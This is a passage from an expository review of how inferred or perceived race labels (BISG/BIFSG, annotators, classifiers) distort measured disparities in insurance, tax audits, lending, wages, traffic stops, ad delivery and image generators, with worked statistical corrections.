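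These labels also differ slightly from self-report, because one person often fills in the census form for a whole household. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* that the method therefore learns to predict the race a householder would report for someone, which may not be the person's own answer.

### Car insurance in North Carolina

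Xin and colleagues linked 1,851,858 North Carolina voters, all with driving licences, to car insurance prices in the 100 ZIP codes with the most voters. They had each voter's self-reported race and also inferred it using BIFSG with maximum classification. The inferred label matched the self-reported one for 81% of voters.

The paper also gives an accuracy for each group, such as 73.9% for Black voters. That figure is the share of people labelled Black who say they are Black. The share of Black voters whom BIFSG labels Black is lower, and can be worked out from the paper's confusion matrix:

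| Group | Voters who report this group | Of those with this inferred label, share who report this group | Of those who report this group, share with this inferred label |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,238,168 | 86% | 91% |
| Black | 433,825 | 74% | 65% |
| Hispanic | 93,774 | 74% | 79% |
| Asian | 31,452 | 67% | 57% |
| Other | 54,639 | 20% | 13% |

BIFSG labelled 140,072 Black voters white, almost a third of all Black voters in the data. It labelled 82,036 white voters Black. They were 7% of white voters but 22% of everyone labelled Black.

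Each voter's price is the mean monthly premium for a person of the same age group and gender in the same ZIP code, quoted for a standard driver with a clean record, good credit and a 2017 Honda Accord. Voters of the same age group and gender in the same ZIP code therefore have the same price, whatever their race, so a racial gap can arise only because racial groups differ in where they live, how old they are and what share are women.

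With self-reported race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters'. By the mixture formula, wrong labels should have shrunk this gap to $1.71. People labelled Black are 74% Black and 22% white, with a few from other groups, so their average premium should be $2.08 above the true white average. People labelled white include enough Black voters to put their average $0.37 above it. Xin and colleagues also got a gap of $1.71 when they gave every voter the average premium of their self-reported group and compared the inferred groups.

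With real premiums and inferred race, however, the gap was $3.42.

| Gap from white voters, dollars a month | Self-reported race | Expected from mixing alone | Inferred race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |
| Other | 2.53 | 1.33 | 2.93 |

The labelling errors here are differential because BIFSG uses the address, which also sets the premium. BIFSG is more likely to label a Black voter white if they live in a mostly white ZIP code, and a white voter Black if they live in a mostly Black one. If premiums are low in the first ZIP code and high in the second, this pair of errors replaces a low premium in the Black group with a high one. The inferred groups are therefore more separated by neighbourhood than the real ones, and the premium gap between them is larger.

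Xin and colleagues checked for this pattern across the 100 ZIP codes. For every 100 Black voters a ZIP code had above the number expected from the statewide rate, BIFSG's count of Black voters there rose by about 22 relative to the true count. For white voters the figure was 18. (The paper defines the error as the true count minus the inferred one, but its results fit only if the true count is subtracted from the inferred one.) After the researchers accounted for local income, poverty and unemployment, the errors that a ZIP code's racial make-up did not explain were still related to the part of the premium that race did not explain.

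Adjusting for other factors, as regulators usually do, did not remove the exaggeration. With age and gender held fixed, the Black-white gap was $2.55 using self-reported race and $3.26 using inferred race. With the three measures of local hardship also held fixed, the gaps were $1.74 and $2.27. The inferred gap was 28% to 31% too large. For Asian and Hispanic voters, the two labels gave almost the same adjusted gaps, differing by at most about 5%.

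This is strong evidence that inferred race can enlarge a gap, but the study's design makes that result more likely. Location is one of only three factors that can affect a premium in these data. Real customers' prices also depend on their driving, credit and cars, which BIFSG does not use, so errors linked to neighbourhood might matter less and the ordinary shrinkage of the gap might matter more.

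### Tax audits by the IRS

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not collect taxpayers' race, and the automated processes that choose most of the low-income claimants it audits do not use race. Elzayn and colleagues examined whether the IRS nevertheless audits Black taxpayers more often. They took about 148 million returns for 2014, of which the IRS had audited about 780,000, and used BIFSG to estimate the probability that each taxpayer was Black.

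They did not trust any single estimate of the gap in audit rates, so they calculated two that they expected to be wrong in opposite directions. The weighted estimator counts each taxpayer partly toward each group, in proportion to their probability of belonging to it. The linear estimator fits a straight line to audit rates against the probability of being Black, and takes the difference between the line's values at probabilities of 0 and 1.

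A small invented example shows why the truth can lie between them. Suppose there are 2,000 taxpayers, and the probabilities are correct on average:

| Probability of being Black | Black taxpayers | Non-Black taxpayers | Audit rate for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 800, audited at 4% | 200, audited at 2% | 3.6% |
| 20% | 200, audited at 3% | 800, audited at 1% | 1.4% |

The tax agency audits 3.8% of Black taxpayers and 1.2% of others, a gap of 2.6 points. The weighted estimator uses only the last column and gives 3.16% and 1.84%, a gap of 1.3 points, because it leaves out the difference in audit rates between Black taxpayers and other people with the same probability. The linear estimator uses the slope of the audit rate, which rises by 2.2 points as the probability rises by 60 points. Over the whole range from 0 to 1, that slope gives a gap of 3.7 points. This is too high because,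 even among people of the same race, those with a higher probability are audited more often, and the estimator counts this as part of the racial gap.

Elzayn and colleagues prove that with accurate probabilities and enough data,

weighted gap = true gap − C₁ / (variance of being Black)

linear gap = true gap + C₂ / (variance of the probability)

C₁ is the average covariance between being Black and being audited among people with the same estimated probability of being Black. C₂ is the average covariance between that probability and being audited among people of the same race. If C₁ and C₂ are both positive, the weighted estimate of the gap is too small and the linear estimate is too large, so the true gap lies between them. If both are negative, the errors are reversed and the true gap still lies between the estimates. If the signs differ, the estimates are either both too large or both too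 small.

There were reasons to expect two positive signs. Black households have lower marriage rates, and unmarried claimants may face more audits because of the rules on claiming children. Some research finds that Black Americans with more distinctively Black names have lower incomes, and audit rates are higher in parts of the lower income range.

Treasury economists matched tax returns to about 2.5 million North Carolina voter records that included self-reported race and found that both covariances were positive. The result held when they weighted the sample to resemble the country. Records from six other states gave similar results, though fewer of those records could be matched.

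The national gap was therefore between 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points, against an overall audit rate of about 0.5%. The IRS audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of others, a large disparity even at the low end. The worst-case bounds of Kallus and colleagues, which assume nothing about how race and audits are related, could not show which group the IRS audited more. Checking the signs of two covariances on a linked sample was enough to narrow the bounds to this range.

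The check worked less well for taxpayers who did not claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low- and middle-income workers. The researchers could not establish the sign of C₂ for this group. In the North Carolina data, the group's true gap was slightly larger than the linear estimate, so its published range of 0.10 to 0.18 points may be too low.

Among people who did claim the credit, the gap was between 1.96 and 2.90 points. Elzayn and colleagues traced much of it to what the selection software is designed to find. In their simulations, software that looked for overclaimed credits selected Black claimants for audit more often than others, while software that looked for the largest total of unpaid tax selected them less often. Finding this required inferred race, but the remedy, changing the software's goal, does not require knowing anyone's race.

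### Loans, where studies disagree about direction

US law requires mortgage lenders to record applicants' race but generally bars lenders from asking for it on other consumer loans, so mortgage files became the usual place to test BISG before regulators used it elsewhere. The US consumer finance regulator tested its own method this way in CFPB (2014). Zhang (2018), in *Assessing Fair Lending Risks Using Race/Ethnicity Proxies*, also used mortgage files and found that BISG predicted recorded race better than surname alone, place alone or a simpler combination of the two. Zhang recommended maximum classification, which estimated differences in mortgage prices more accurately than the methods then in use.

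Reports conflict on the direction of the errors. Xin and colleagues first cite Zhang's study as finding both overestimates and underestimates, and later as finding overestimates. They also cite research by Voicu in which the direction depended on how the analyst used the probabilities.

Greenwald and colleagues found that BISG underestimated the gap in loan approval rates between Black and non-Black applicants by 43%. They studied applications that small businesses made between 2017 and 2019 through Lendio, an online marketplace. Lenders approved non-Black applicants 2.3 percentage points more often than Black applicants when labels came from photographs, and 1.3 points more often when labels came from BISG.

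The photographs came from applicants' LinkedIn profiles. A model trained on about 170,000 pictures of company founders sorted the applicants into Black and non-Black, and people then reviewed the results. The study therefore compares two inferred labels, one of which estimates the race an applicant appears to be. Greenwald and colleagues call this image label "true" race for convenience, but say that no single measure is the truth for everyone. If loan officers discriminate by appearance, the image label may be better than self-reported race for studying that discrimination. But officers who never see the applicant can react only to other signs of race.

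The researchers compared the image and BISG labels with self-reported race for 22,618 borrowers in a federal loan programme during the pandemic. The image label had a correlation of 0.87 with self-report. The BISG label's correlation was much lower, reported as 0.52 in one place in the paper and 0.37 in another. Of the roughly 3,600 borrowers who were Black by self-report or by BISG, only 26% were Black by both measures. Another 46% were Black only by BISG, and 28% only by self-report.

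This poor result is partly due to how Greenwald and colleagues made the labels. They assigned each person's label at random, using the BISG probabilities, so someone with a 20% probability of being Black had a 20% chance of being labelled Black. This produces many more individual errors than picking each person's most likely race, but averaged over many draws, it gives the same gap as the weighted estimator.

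That explains much of the disagreement. In Chen and colleagues' mortgage data too, the weighted estimator understated the Black-white gap in approvals, while single labels overstated it, as they did for car insurance. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* likewise attributes the Lendio result to the estimator and proposes replacing it instead of looking for better race predictions. A finding that BISG "overstates" or "understates" disparities is therefore of little use without the estimator and the outcome.

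Greenwald and colleagues give another reason for an underestimate: lenders may react to the label. If a regulator measures fairness with BISG, a lender can improve its score by approving more people with high BISG probabilities, whatever their actual race. Approving Black applicants with ambiguous surnames in mostly white areas would not improve its score. In a model fitted to the Lendio data, an unregulated lender has a true gap of 4.44 points, and BISG captures 3.56 of them. If the regulator requires the BISG gap to be zero, the lender complies, but a true gap of 1.09 points remains.

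The data are consistent with this account but do not establish it. The model also produces an underestimate without regulation, so an underestimate is not evidence that lenders are gaming the measure. The results also may not apply to all small firms, because the researchers could match photographs for only about 11,000 of the 161,000 businesses.

Among applicants labeled Black by at least one source, those with a postgraduate degree were 5 percentage points more likely than others to be Black people whom BISG had missed. An audit based on BISG would therefore provide too little information about how lenders treat highly educated Black applicants.

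### Direction and size

*Imperfect Inferences* (Rieke, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) describes a dispute over whether companies should infer race at all. Advocates think companies need inference to understand and address discrimination. Sceptics object that the guesses are inaccurate, that the categories are themselves questionable, and that inferred data may encourage small changes to algorithms where more radical ones are needed. The paper adds evidence from Uber users who reported their own race and agreed to share it for research. These self-reports are valuable because they come from the platform's own users, whose race an auditor would otherwise have to guess, although people who agree to share their race may differ from those who refuse.

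An auditor needs less accuracy to find which group is worse off than to measure the size of the gap. In the North Carolina insurance data and the Lendio loans, estimates based on inferred race identified the right group as worse off but got the size of the gap wrong, by 29% in one direction and 43% in the other. An auditor who only wants to decide where to investigate could tolerate such errors. They matter much more when a rule depends on the size of the gap, as in a draft Colorado insurance regulation that would require further tests only if the gap exceeded a set threshold.

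Even the direction of a measured gap is reliable only when the true gap is large compared with the error. If BIFSG had added the same $0.77 to a true Black-white insurance gap of zero, an auditor would have reported a disparity that did not exist.

### Three labels for Brazilian workers

The studies above treat one label as the standard and judge the others by how accurately they match it. In *A Constructivist Perspective on Empirical Discrimination Research*, Rose (2022) argues that people discriminate based on the group they perceive someone to belong to, so researchers should measure how appearance and other signs lead to a perceived race instead of relying on recorded race.

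*Perceptions of Race in the Labor Market* (Sant'Anna, Sardoschau and Schmeißer, 2026) links two records of race for 330,000 workers in Brazil between 2003 and 2015. Brazilian employers report each worker's race to the government, and candidates for political office declare their own. The researchers also used software to measure skin tone in the candidates' official photographs. Because of how the data were linked, every worker in them had run for office, mostly for a part-time seat on a municipal council, and about 85% had lost. They were slightly older and more often male than other workers, but had similar education and average pay.

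Employers and workers disagreed on whether the worker was white in more than 20% of cases. Employers recorded self-declared non-white workers as white much more often than the reverse. Different employers also recorded different races for the same worker in about 20% of cases. Most of the mismatches involved people with intermediate skin tones. In a larger file of about 45 million workers, differences in how workplaces classify people accounted for about a third of the variation in recorded race.

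As expected, employers were 11 percentage points more likely to record workers as non-white if their skin was one standard deviation darker. But among workers with the same skin tone, university graduates were 10 points more likely to be recorded as white than people who had not finished high school. Higher past pay and longer service had a similar effect. The pattern held among people who did the same job in the same firm, and among people who declared the same race.

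The recorded label therefore depends partly on things that also affect wages. An auditor who regards self-declared race as the truth would call this differential error, because non-white workers with good prospects are more likely to be recorded as white, which widens the wage gap measured with recorded labels. The employer's label is the right one for studying how employers treat workers they see as non-white, but it may partly result from the worker's success.

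The wage gap varied with the label and with the method:

| Measure | Gap with no adjustment | Gap after the strictest adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Race recorded by the employer | 14.8% | 2.1% |
| Skin tone, for each standard deviation darker | 2.6% | about 80% smaller |
| Skin tone gap, scaled by its effect on recorded race | 23.5% | 8.0% |

The strictest adjustment compares people with similar characteristics who do the same job in the same firm. The 2.6% is not directly comparable to the 14.8%, because it describes a step in skin tone and not a difference between two groups. The last row converts it to a group difference. A step of one standard deviation lowers wages by 2.6% and raises the chance of being recorded as non-white by 11 percentage points. If the whole effect on wages came from being seen as non-white, moving from certainly white to certainly non-white would lower wages by 2.6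 / 0.11, or about 24%.

Scaling also helps when skin-tone readings vary from picture to picture, a familiar problem in studies that use photographs. For workers who had run for office several times and so had several photographs, Sant'Anna and colleagues used half of each person's photographs to predict the skin tone in the other half. This more than doubled the estimated effect of skin tone on wages. Noisy readings weaken skin tone's link with recorded race and its link with wages by the same proportion, so the noise cancels when one link is divided by the other.

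Sant’Anna and colleagues conclude that the usual adjustments make racial wage gaps look too small. Holding education fixed removes the effect of education on pay, but it also removes some of the differences in how employers perceive race. That argument is convincing up to a point, but it does not show that the scaled figure is correct. The calculation assumes that skin tone affects wages only by changing whether an employer sees someone as non-white. This assumption fails if employers pay darker workers less within the non-white group, or if there are differences in productivity that the data do not record. Sant’Anna and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities.

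### The same driver with two recorded races

*Testing for racial bias using inconsistent perceptions of race*, the study of traffic stops described earlier, relies only on disagreement between labels for its evidence. Gera and Pierson began with stops by state patrols in Arizona, Colorado and Texas that they could link to individual drivers. About 17% of drivers had been stopped more than once, and officers had recorded 9% of those drivers as different races at different stops. Three-quarters of this last group had been recorded as white at one stop and Hispanic at another, and the study analyzed these 54,170 drivers and their 157,755 stops.

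An ordinary comparison of Hispanic and white drivers would have to account for every other difference between them, including where and how they drive. Gera and Pierson avoid this by comparing each driver only with themselves. Their regression is

searched = driver's own baseline + δ × (recorded as Hispanic) + other factors + chance

The baseline accounts for everything about the driver that stays the same from stop to stop, including their self-reported race. The coefficient δ is the difference in the chance of a search when an officer records the same driver as Hispanic instead of white. It was 0.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 0.5), about a quarter of the average search rate of 1.7%.

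A factor that varies between stops could still produce the difference without bias. For example, some officers might both search more often and record more people as Hispanic. The estimate stayed similar when Gera and Pierson accounted for the officer, the county, and the date and time. They also considered whether a search gives an officer more time to look at the driver and revise a first impression. Only Arizona recorded how long stops lasted, and there the difference was 0.6 points after they adjusted for duration.

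Officers in some places have recorded minority drivers as white to hide how often they search them. This would make the estimate too small, because searches of drivers seen as Hispanic would count as searches of white drivers. Gera and Pierson left out the periods for which earlier research had found evidence of the practice.

The method does not require self-reported labels, but researchers must know that the recorded labels are officers' perceptions. If some drivers had stated their own race, a change in the record might reflect a different form or a different answer rather than a difference in how officers saw them. The files alone may not show how race was recorded, so Gera and Pierson asked all three state patrols, which confirmed that officers record the race they perceive.

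## Audits of platforms that cannot see users' race

Researchers who link records can see each person's race label and outcome. Outside auditors of an advertising platform cannot, because the platform chooses which users see an ad and gives the advertiser only totals. The platform's own staff have data on each user, but it seldom includes race. Both outside auditors and staff have therefore turned to inferred or perceived labels.

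### Two ads, one audience

Suppose an advertiser asks a platform to show a job ad to men and women alike, and mostly men see it. The delivery algorithm may have favoured men, but other advertisers may also have bid more for women's attention, or more men may have been online. To separate these explanations, auditors buy two ads at the same time for the same audience, such as one for a job that mostly men do and one for a job that mostly women do. Competing bids and who is online affect both ads equally, so a difference between their viewers comes from the algorithm. According to *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2025), no other known method isolates the algorithm's effect. A 2019 audit of this kind found that Facebook delivered job and housing ads unevenly by gender and race even when the advertiser targeted everyone equally.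 That audit became a starting point for a US government lawsuit against Meta, Facebook's owner.

To audit by race, researchers usually build the audience from public voter files, which record race in only a few US states. They then choose the audience so that a total the platform does report indicates race, for example by taking Black voters from some towns and white voters from others. In states whose voter files don't record race, the auditor has to guess it from surname and address, typically with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG).

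The usual corrections for wrong guesses about race, such as the weighted estimator and BIRDiE, don't work here because they need both race probabilities and an outcome for each person, and the platform reports how many people saw an ad but not which ones. The auditor also has to give each person a single race label, because the method requires assigning each person to one half of the audience.

### How wrong labels carry through to delivery

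Imana and colleagues applied BISG to 100,000 North Carolina voters whose race is recorded in the voter file, and labelled each person as a given race if their estimated probability for it exceeded 50%. Of those labelled Black, 50% were Black, 47% were white and 3% were of another race. Of those labelled white, 14% were Black. In Xin and colleagues' North Carolina data, 74% of the people labelled Black were Black, but that study also used first names and covered only 100 ZIP codes. Error rates from one audit therefore don't reliably predict those in another.

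The researchers then simulated two ads. The neutral ad reaches 6.5% of the target audience, regardless of race. The skewed ad reaches Black people at S times that rate and everyone else at 2 − S times, so S = 1 means no skew. In their main example, S is 0.87, and the auditor targets 15,000 people labelled Black and 15,000 labelled white.

| | Correct labels | BISG labels | BISG labels, corrected |
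|---|---|---|---|
| Black viewers of the skewed ad | 848 | 976 | 544 |
| White viewers of the skewed ad | 1,102 | 1,065 | 1,429 |
| Black share, skewed ad | 43.5% | 47.8% | 27.6% |
| Black share, neutral ad | 50.0% | 50.0% | 33.1% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 6.5 | 2.2 | 5.5 |
| Gap divided by its standard error | 4.07 | 1.39 | 3.73 |

The gap is statistically significant only if the value in the last row exceeds 1.64. With BISG labels the value is not that high, so the auditor misses a real bias.

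The auditor believes the target audience is half Black, but only about a third of it is. This mistake alone does not distort the comparison, because it affects both ads equally, and Imana and colleagues prove that an algorithm with no skew still shows no gap. But some people labelled Black are not Black, and the skewed ad reaches them at the higher rate for non-Black people, which hides much of the shortfall among Black people.

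The gap shrinks to roughly its true size times the multiplier for two groups, a + b − 1, where a is the share of people labelled Black who are Black (0.50) and b is the share of people labelled white who are not Black (0.86). This gives about 0.35. The exact multiplier is 0.34, because the two labelled groups are no longer equally likely to see the skewed ad. Imana and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, errors only shrink a gap, although they had expected that errors could also exaggerate it.

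They repeated the simulation for many values of S, several audience sizes and three BISG cut-offs. This table shows the true gaps, in percentage points, that an auditor with correct labels would detect but an auditor with uncorrected BISG labels would miss:

| People targeted | 50% cut-off | 70% cut-off | 90% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.5 to 13.5 | 4.5 to 9.5 | 4.5 to 6.5 |
| 30,000 | 2.5 to 7.5 | 2.5 to 5 | 2.5 to 4 |
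| 60,000 | 1.5 to 5 | 1.5 to 4 | 1.5 to 2.5 |

An audience of 10,000 yields about 650 viewers per ad. With that many viewers and the lowest cut-off, an algorithm could show an ad to a group that is 37% Black instead of 50%, and the audit would find no statistically significant skew. A higher cut-off makes skew easier to detect, but it excludes people whose names and addresses are weak evidence of race, so filling the audience requires a larger pool of voters.

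### Correcting the totals

The auditor can estimate the true gap without knowing who saw the ad. Let x be the rate at which the skewed ad reached Black people and y the rate at which it reached everyone else. The 15,000 people labelled Black are 49.7% Black, and 976 of them saw the ad. The 15,000 labelled white are 14.4% Black, and 1,065 of them saw it. So

0.497x + 0.503y = 976 / 15,000

0.144x + 0.856y = 1,065 / 15,000

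The solution is x = 5.7% and y = 7.3%. Applying these rates to the 9,621 Black and 19,460 white people the auditor expects in the target audience gives the 544 and 1,429 viewers in the table. BIRDiE solves the same kind of equations, but with thousands of surnames instead of two labels.

The corrected gap of 5.5 points is a much better estimate than 2.2, but the claim that it is statistically significant is doubtful. The correction is a fixed calculation on totals the auditor already had, so it cannot add evidence. It multiplies both the gap and the effect of chance by about 2.5, yet the significance test treats the corrected counts as if the auditor had observed them. With a proper margin of error, the corrected gap would still be only about 1.4 standard errors from zero. By the same arithmetic, an algorithm with no skew would fail the corrected test in about a quarter of audits, when it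 should fail in only one in twenty. The worked example does not reveal this problem because it uses average counts, with no chance variation.

An auditor with labels this poor would need an audience between eight and nine times as large to match the strength of an audit with correct labels, because the values in the last row of the first table grow with the square root of the number of people.

The correction also assumes that the error rates from the reference sample hold in the audience. Imana and colleagues advise measuring the rates again for each place and method, and leave uncertainty in them to future work. They further assume that the algorithm responds to true race and that labelling errors are unrelated to delivery. In partial support, they note that Meta's delivery decisions use detailed data on users' behaviour rather than BISG.

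But behaviour and BISG's race estimates can both reflect where someone lives. The errors in those estimates may then be differential, and the measured gap could exceed the true one, as it did for North Carolina car insurance.

The error rates came from real people, but the ads and their delivery were simulated. Simulation was a sensible choice, because nobody knows the true skew of a real platform and buying enough ads to cover every condition would be expensive. However, the study doesn't show whether a real algorithm behaves like the simulated one, or whether the error rates measured among voters also hold for voters who use the platform.

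### Meta: estimated race in ad delivery

The government and Meta settled the lawsuit in June 2022. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, Meta paid the maximum penalty of $115,054 and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System for housing ads. Austin (2023), a Meta vice president, describes the system in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*. Once enough people have seen an ad, the system compares their make-up with that of the eligible audience the advertiser chose, and it keeps adjusting delivery to bring the two closer. It estimates race with BISG and adds random noise to the totals to protect individuals' privacy. Meta launched it for US housing ads in January 2023 and had extended it to employment and credit ads by October.

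"Variance" here means the difference between the two audiences. Meta's compliance reports summarise it as "coverage", a pass rate across ads, which shows how often the gap was acceptable but not how large it typically was. The settlement's outside reviewer, the consultancy Guidehouse, recalculated coverage from totals that Meta supplied. Its results matched Meta's exactly and exceeded the required levels in the first reporting period. The match confirms Meta's arithmetic but not the accuracy of its race labels, since both calculations used the same race estimates. In a later review, Guidehouse used synthetic data to study how much the BISG cut-off and the added noise affected the results.

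In principle, BISG labels suit the harm fairly well. Nobody looks at a user's face when an algorithm places an ad, and BISG estimates the race people report, which is likely to correlate with differences in behaviour that the algorithm uses. But Meta assigns the labels with a 50% cut-off, and Imana and colleagues could not establish whether its system allows for the resulting errors. Their worked example applies to Meta's comparison too, because the neutral ad's viewers in it have the same make-up as the target audience. In that example, a true shortfall of 5.5 points would appear as 2.2. Meta's error rates may differ, but if its labels shrink gaps, some ads pass that should not. A system that uses estimated race to adjust delivery could also meet its target for estimated race but miss it for self-reported race, like the lender in Greenwald and colleagues' model.

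Imana and Heidemann (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, criticise the settlement for counting impressions, meaning each time an ad appears on a screen, rather than the number of different people who see it. Showing one Black user the same housing ad five times therefore counts as much as showing it to five Black users. Better race labels would not fix this. The Justice Department announced that court oversight under the agreement on compliance targets was to last through June 27, 2026.

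### LinkedIn: probabilities under privacy limits

About 6% of LinkedIn's US members have told the company their race in a voluntary survey. According to Osoba, He and colleagues (2026) in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, LinkedIn does not rely on these answers alone because people who respond differ from those who don't. When the team tried to adjust for this statistically, the estimates had the right direction but an unreliable size. LinkedIn combines the survey answers with BISG probabilities and uses the weighted estimator, so it never assigns anyone a single race.

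Its privacy protections also add some error. Before each measurement, software randomly changes about 5% of the survey answers to another category. It also lowers probabilities above 82.5% by a small random amount, so that nobody can identify the survey respondents by their near-certain labels. One team holds the race probabilities and another holds the outcomes, and encryption lets them calculate group averages without either team seeing both for any member.

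Osoba and colleagues report results for two ranking systems:

- **Ranking members.** For each pair of neighbours in a ranked list, the test compares how relevant the two people turned out to be. If the lower-ranked person tends to be more relevant when they belong to a particular group, the system ranks that group too low. The researchers combined Black, Hispanic and Native American members and compared them with everyone else. They found no significant sign of unfair ranking in the top six positions.
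- **Recommending items to members.** The test compares how good the recommendations were for viewers in six racial categories. The groups' 96% confidence intervals overlapped, which LinkedIn classes as low bias.

These are weak grounds for concluding that there is no gap. The weighted estimator often understates gaps, and Osoba and colleagues warn that members with ambiguous names and addresses pull measured disparities towards zero. The confidence intervals leave out the uncertainty in the race estimates. Because the intervals must not overlap, the gap between two groups measured with equal precision must also be about one and a half times as large as an ordinary significance test at the 5% level would require.

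In the viewer test, every group's score was below 80% of the score for the full test data, probably because BISG works only for US members and privacy laws excluded some states. The comparison between groups can still be fair, but it may not describe LinkedIn's users as a whole.

An estimate of self-reported race suits the recommendation test, which measures whether the product works equally well for members of each group. It suits the member ranking less clearly, because if relevance is measured by how recruiters respond to profiles, they may have reacted to a name and a photograph. Members they see as Black could then receive fewer responses, and the test would count their lower ranking as justified. Perceived race would be the better label for finding that harm, but using it would not correct the measure of relevance.

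### Airbnb: race as others perceive it

Airbnb measures whether hosts accept bookings from guests of different races equally often. According to Imana and colleagues, people at an outside partner look at users' names and photographs and record the race they perceive. Airbnb limits what anyone can learn about individuals by requiring each record to resemble a minimum number of others.

Of the three companies, Airbnb has the label that best fits its question. A host who discriminates knows a guest's name and photograph but not the guest's census answer, so self-reported labels would miscount guests like Dana, whom strangers take for white. BISG would also be a poor substitute because it relies on the guest's surname and home address, which don't show the skin colour that a photograph can reveal.

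The annotators should see only what the host sees before making a decision. If a host decides before the photograph appears, the label should come from the name alone, because the photograph could change the annotator's answer but could not have affected the host's decision. Even with the same information, an annotator's judgement may differ from the host's, just as Brazilian employers sometimes disagreed about the same worker's race. If hosts and annotators disagree at random, the measured gap will be smaller than the gap guests experience.

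## Generated images, where only perception and classifiers are available

An auditor of an image generator cannot ask the people in the images their race, as a platform could ask its users, because those people do not exist. If the prompt names a group, it can serve as the label. Otherwise, the label must come from a person who looks at the image or from a model that imitates such a person. Most audits use prompts that name no group, such as "a doctor", to see which groups the generator draws by default.

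Perceived labels suit these audits in principle. If a generator draws nearly every doctor as a white man, the harm comes from what viewers see. But viewers disagree about which group a face belongs to, and an audit may involve tens of thousands of pictures, so most auditors use a classifier to label the pictures and then count the people in each group.

### Counting with a classifier

The auditor generates many images, runs a classifier on them, and compares each group's share with a target, often an equal split. *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung, 2023) tested how accurate this method is. As ground truth, it used paid workers' labels for about 9,000 faces from each of two face generators, StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin, and about 2,000 from the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion.

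Workers labeled 64.2% of StyleGAN2's faces as female. A classifier that was right for 94.7% of women and 98.3% of men labeled 61.0% as female. Its average accuracy was about 97%, but its error was 3.2 percentage points, or 4.98% of the true share. A weaker classifier, right for 80.1% of women and 91.9% of men, labeled 53.2% as female, which makes the generator look almost balanced.

A count is correct only if the two kinds of mistake cancel. Let p be the true share of group A, c the share of A faces that the classifier gets right, and d the same for group B. Then

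measured share of A = p × c + (1 − p) × (1 − d)

For StyleGAN2, the classifier misses 5.3% of the women, which lowers their share by 3.4 points, and labels 1.7% of the men as women, which raises it by 0.6. Together, these errors account for 2.8 of the 3.2 points. The remaining 0.4 probably arose because the classifier was slightly less accurate on generated faces than on the real ones used to measure its accuracy.

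### How a debiasing method can seem to work or fail

Suppose a generator makes 500 faces of group A and 500 of group B, and a classifier labels 98% of the A faces and 90% of the B faces correctly. The classifier counts 490 + 50 = 540 faces as A and 460 as B, so the measured split is 54/46 instead of 50/50. Its totals would be correct only if about 83% of the faces were A, because only then would the number of A faces labeled B equal the number of B faces labeled A.

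Developers of debiasing methods make the count before and after applying the method. With this classifier, the result can be badly misleading:

| True share of A, before and after | Measured share of A, before and after | True distance from 50% | Measured distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41% → 50% | 46.1% → 54.0% | 9 → 0 | 3.9 → 4.0 |
| 50% → 45.5% | 54.0% → 50.0% | 0 → 4.5 | 4.0 → 0 |
| 70% → 60% | 71.6% → 62.8% | 20 → 10 | 21.6 → 12.8 |

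In the first row, the method achieves perfect balance, but the classifier detects no change. In the second row, the method makes a balanced generator unbalanced, but the classifier's results suggest that it improved the balance. In the third row, the classifier correctly detects an improvement because both versions are well above 50%.

A method can also change how accurately the classifier labels the faces. If it leaves the true mix at 50/50 but makes the B faces more typical, so that the classifier gets 98% of them right, the classifier's count moves from 54/46 to 50/50.

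Teo and colleagues doubt some published gains for this reason. One debiasing method reported a 2.35% improvement in fairness over its baseline, and two later methods, one of them by Teo and colleagues, reported improvements of 0.75% and 0.32% over the first. All three figures are smaller than the 4.98% error above, the smallest they found for gender on StyleGAN2. This comparison supports their doubt but doesn't settle it, because a classifier used to measure both a method and its baseline makes many of the same mistakes on each.

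### CLEAM

Teo and colleagues' correction, called CLEAM, solves the formula for the true share:

corrected share of A = (measured share − (1 − d)) / (c − (1 − d))

For StyleGAN2, the correction gives (0.610 − 0.017) / (0.947 − 0.017) = 63.8%, which reduces the error from 4.98% to 0.62%. For the invented classifier, it gives (0.54 − 0.10) / 0.88 = 50%. Imana and colleagues used a similar correction for advertising totals.

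CLEAM also corrects the margin of error. With 30 batches of 400 faces, the uncorrected 95% interval for StyleGAN2 was 60.2% to 61.8%, which is narrow but excludes the true value. The corrected interval was 62.9% to 64.6%. CLEAM treats the classifier's accuracy as known exactly, so the corrected interval would be too narrow if that accuracy were estimated from a small sample.

The correction matters less when the classifier is very accurate and the differences are large. Teo and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion four prompts that began "a photo with the face of" and ended differently, then used CLIP to label the gender of the faces. With "an individual", 18.6% of the faces were women, and CLIP's labels gave 20.3%. With "a person", 54.8% were women, and CLIP's labels gave 55.6%. Changing the ending moved the true share by 36 percentage points, while CLIP's error was never more than 1.7 points.

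Like other corrections, CLEAM depends on a reference label. Teo and colleagues checked it against paid workers' impressions, so a corrected share estimates the share those workers would have counted. They tested only traits with two categories. Race is harder to correct for, because more categories allow more kinds of error and people agree less about the correct label.

### Vision-language models and their human referees

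Auditors still count the images in each group and compare the totals. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025), like earlier work, scores generators by how far the measured shares are from an equal split. The labeller is now often a vision-language model that answers questions about a picture, and many studies now test their labeller on generated images.

*BiasIG* (2026) compared several models with ten trained annotators from varied backgrounds on 1,000 generated images. CLIP matched the annotators on sex for 87.2% of images, on race for 71.4% and on age for 37.9%. InternVL, a newer vision-language model, scored 100%, 74.3% and 82.1%. After further training on FairFace, whose labels come from crowd workers, it reached 100%, 98.6% and 95.2%. These are the highest figures for any labeller here, but they only measure agreement with ten people. *BiasIG* describes the model as surpassing human consensus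 in ambiguous cases, but a test scored against human labels cannot show this.

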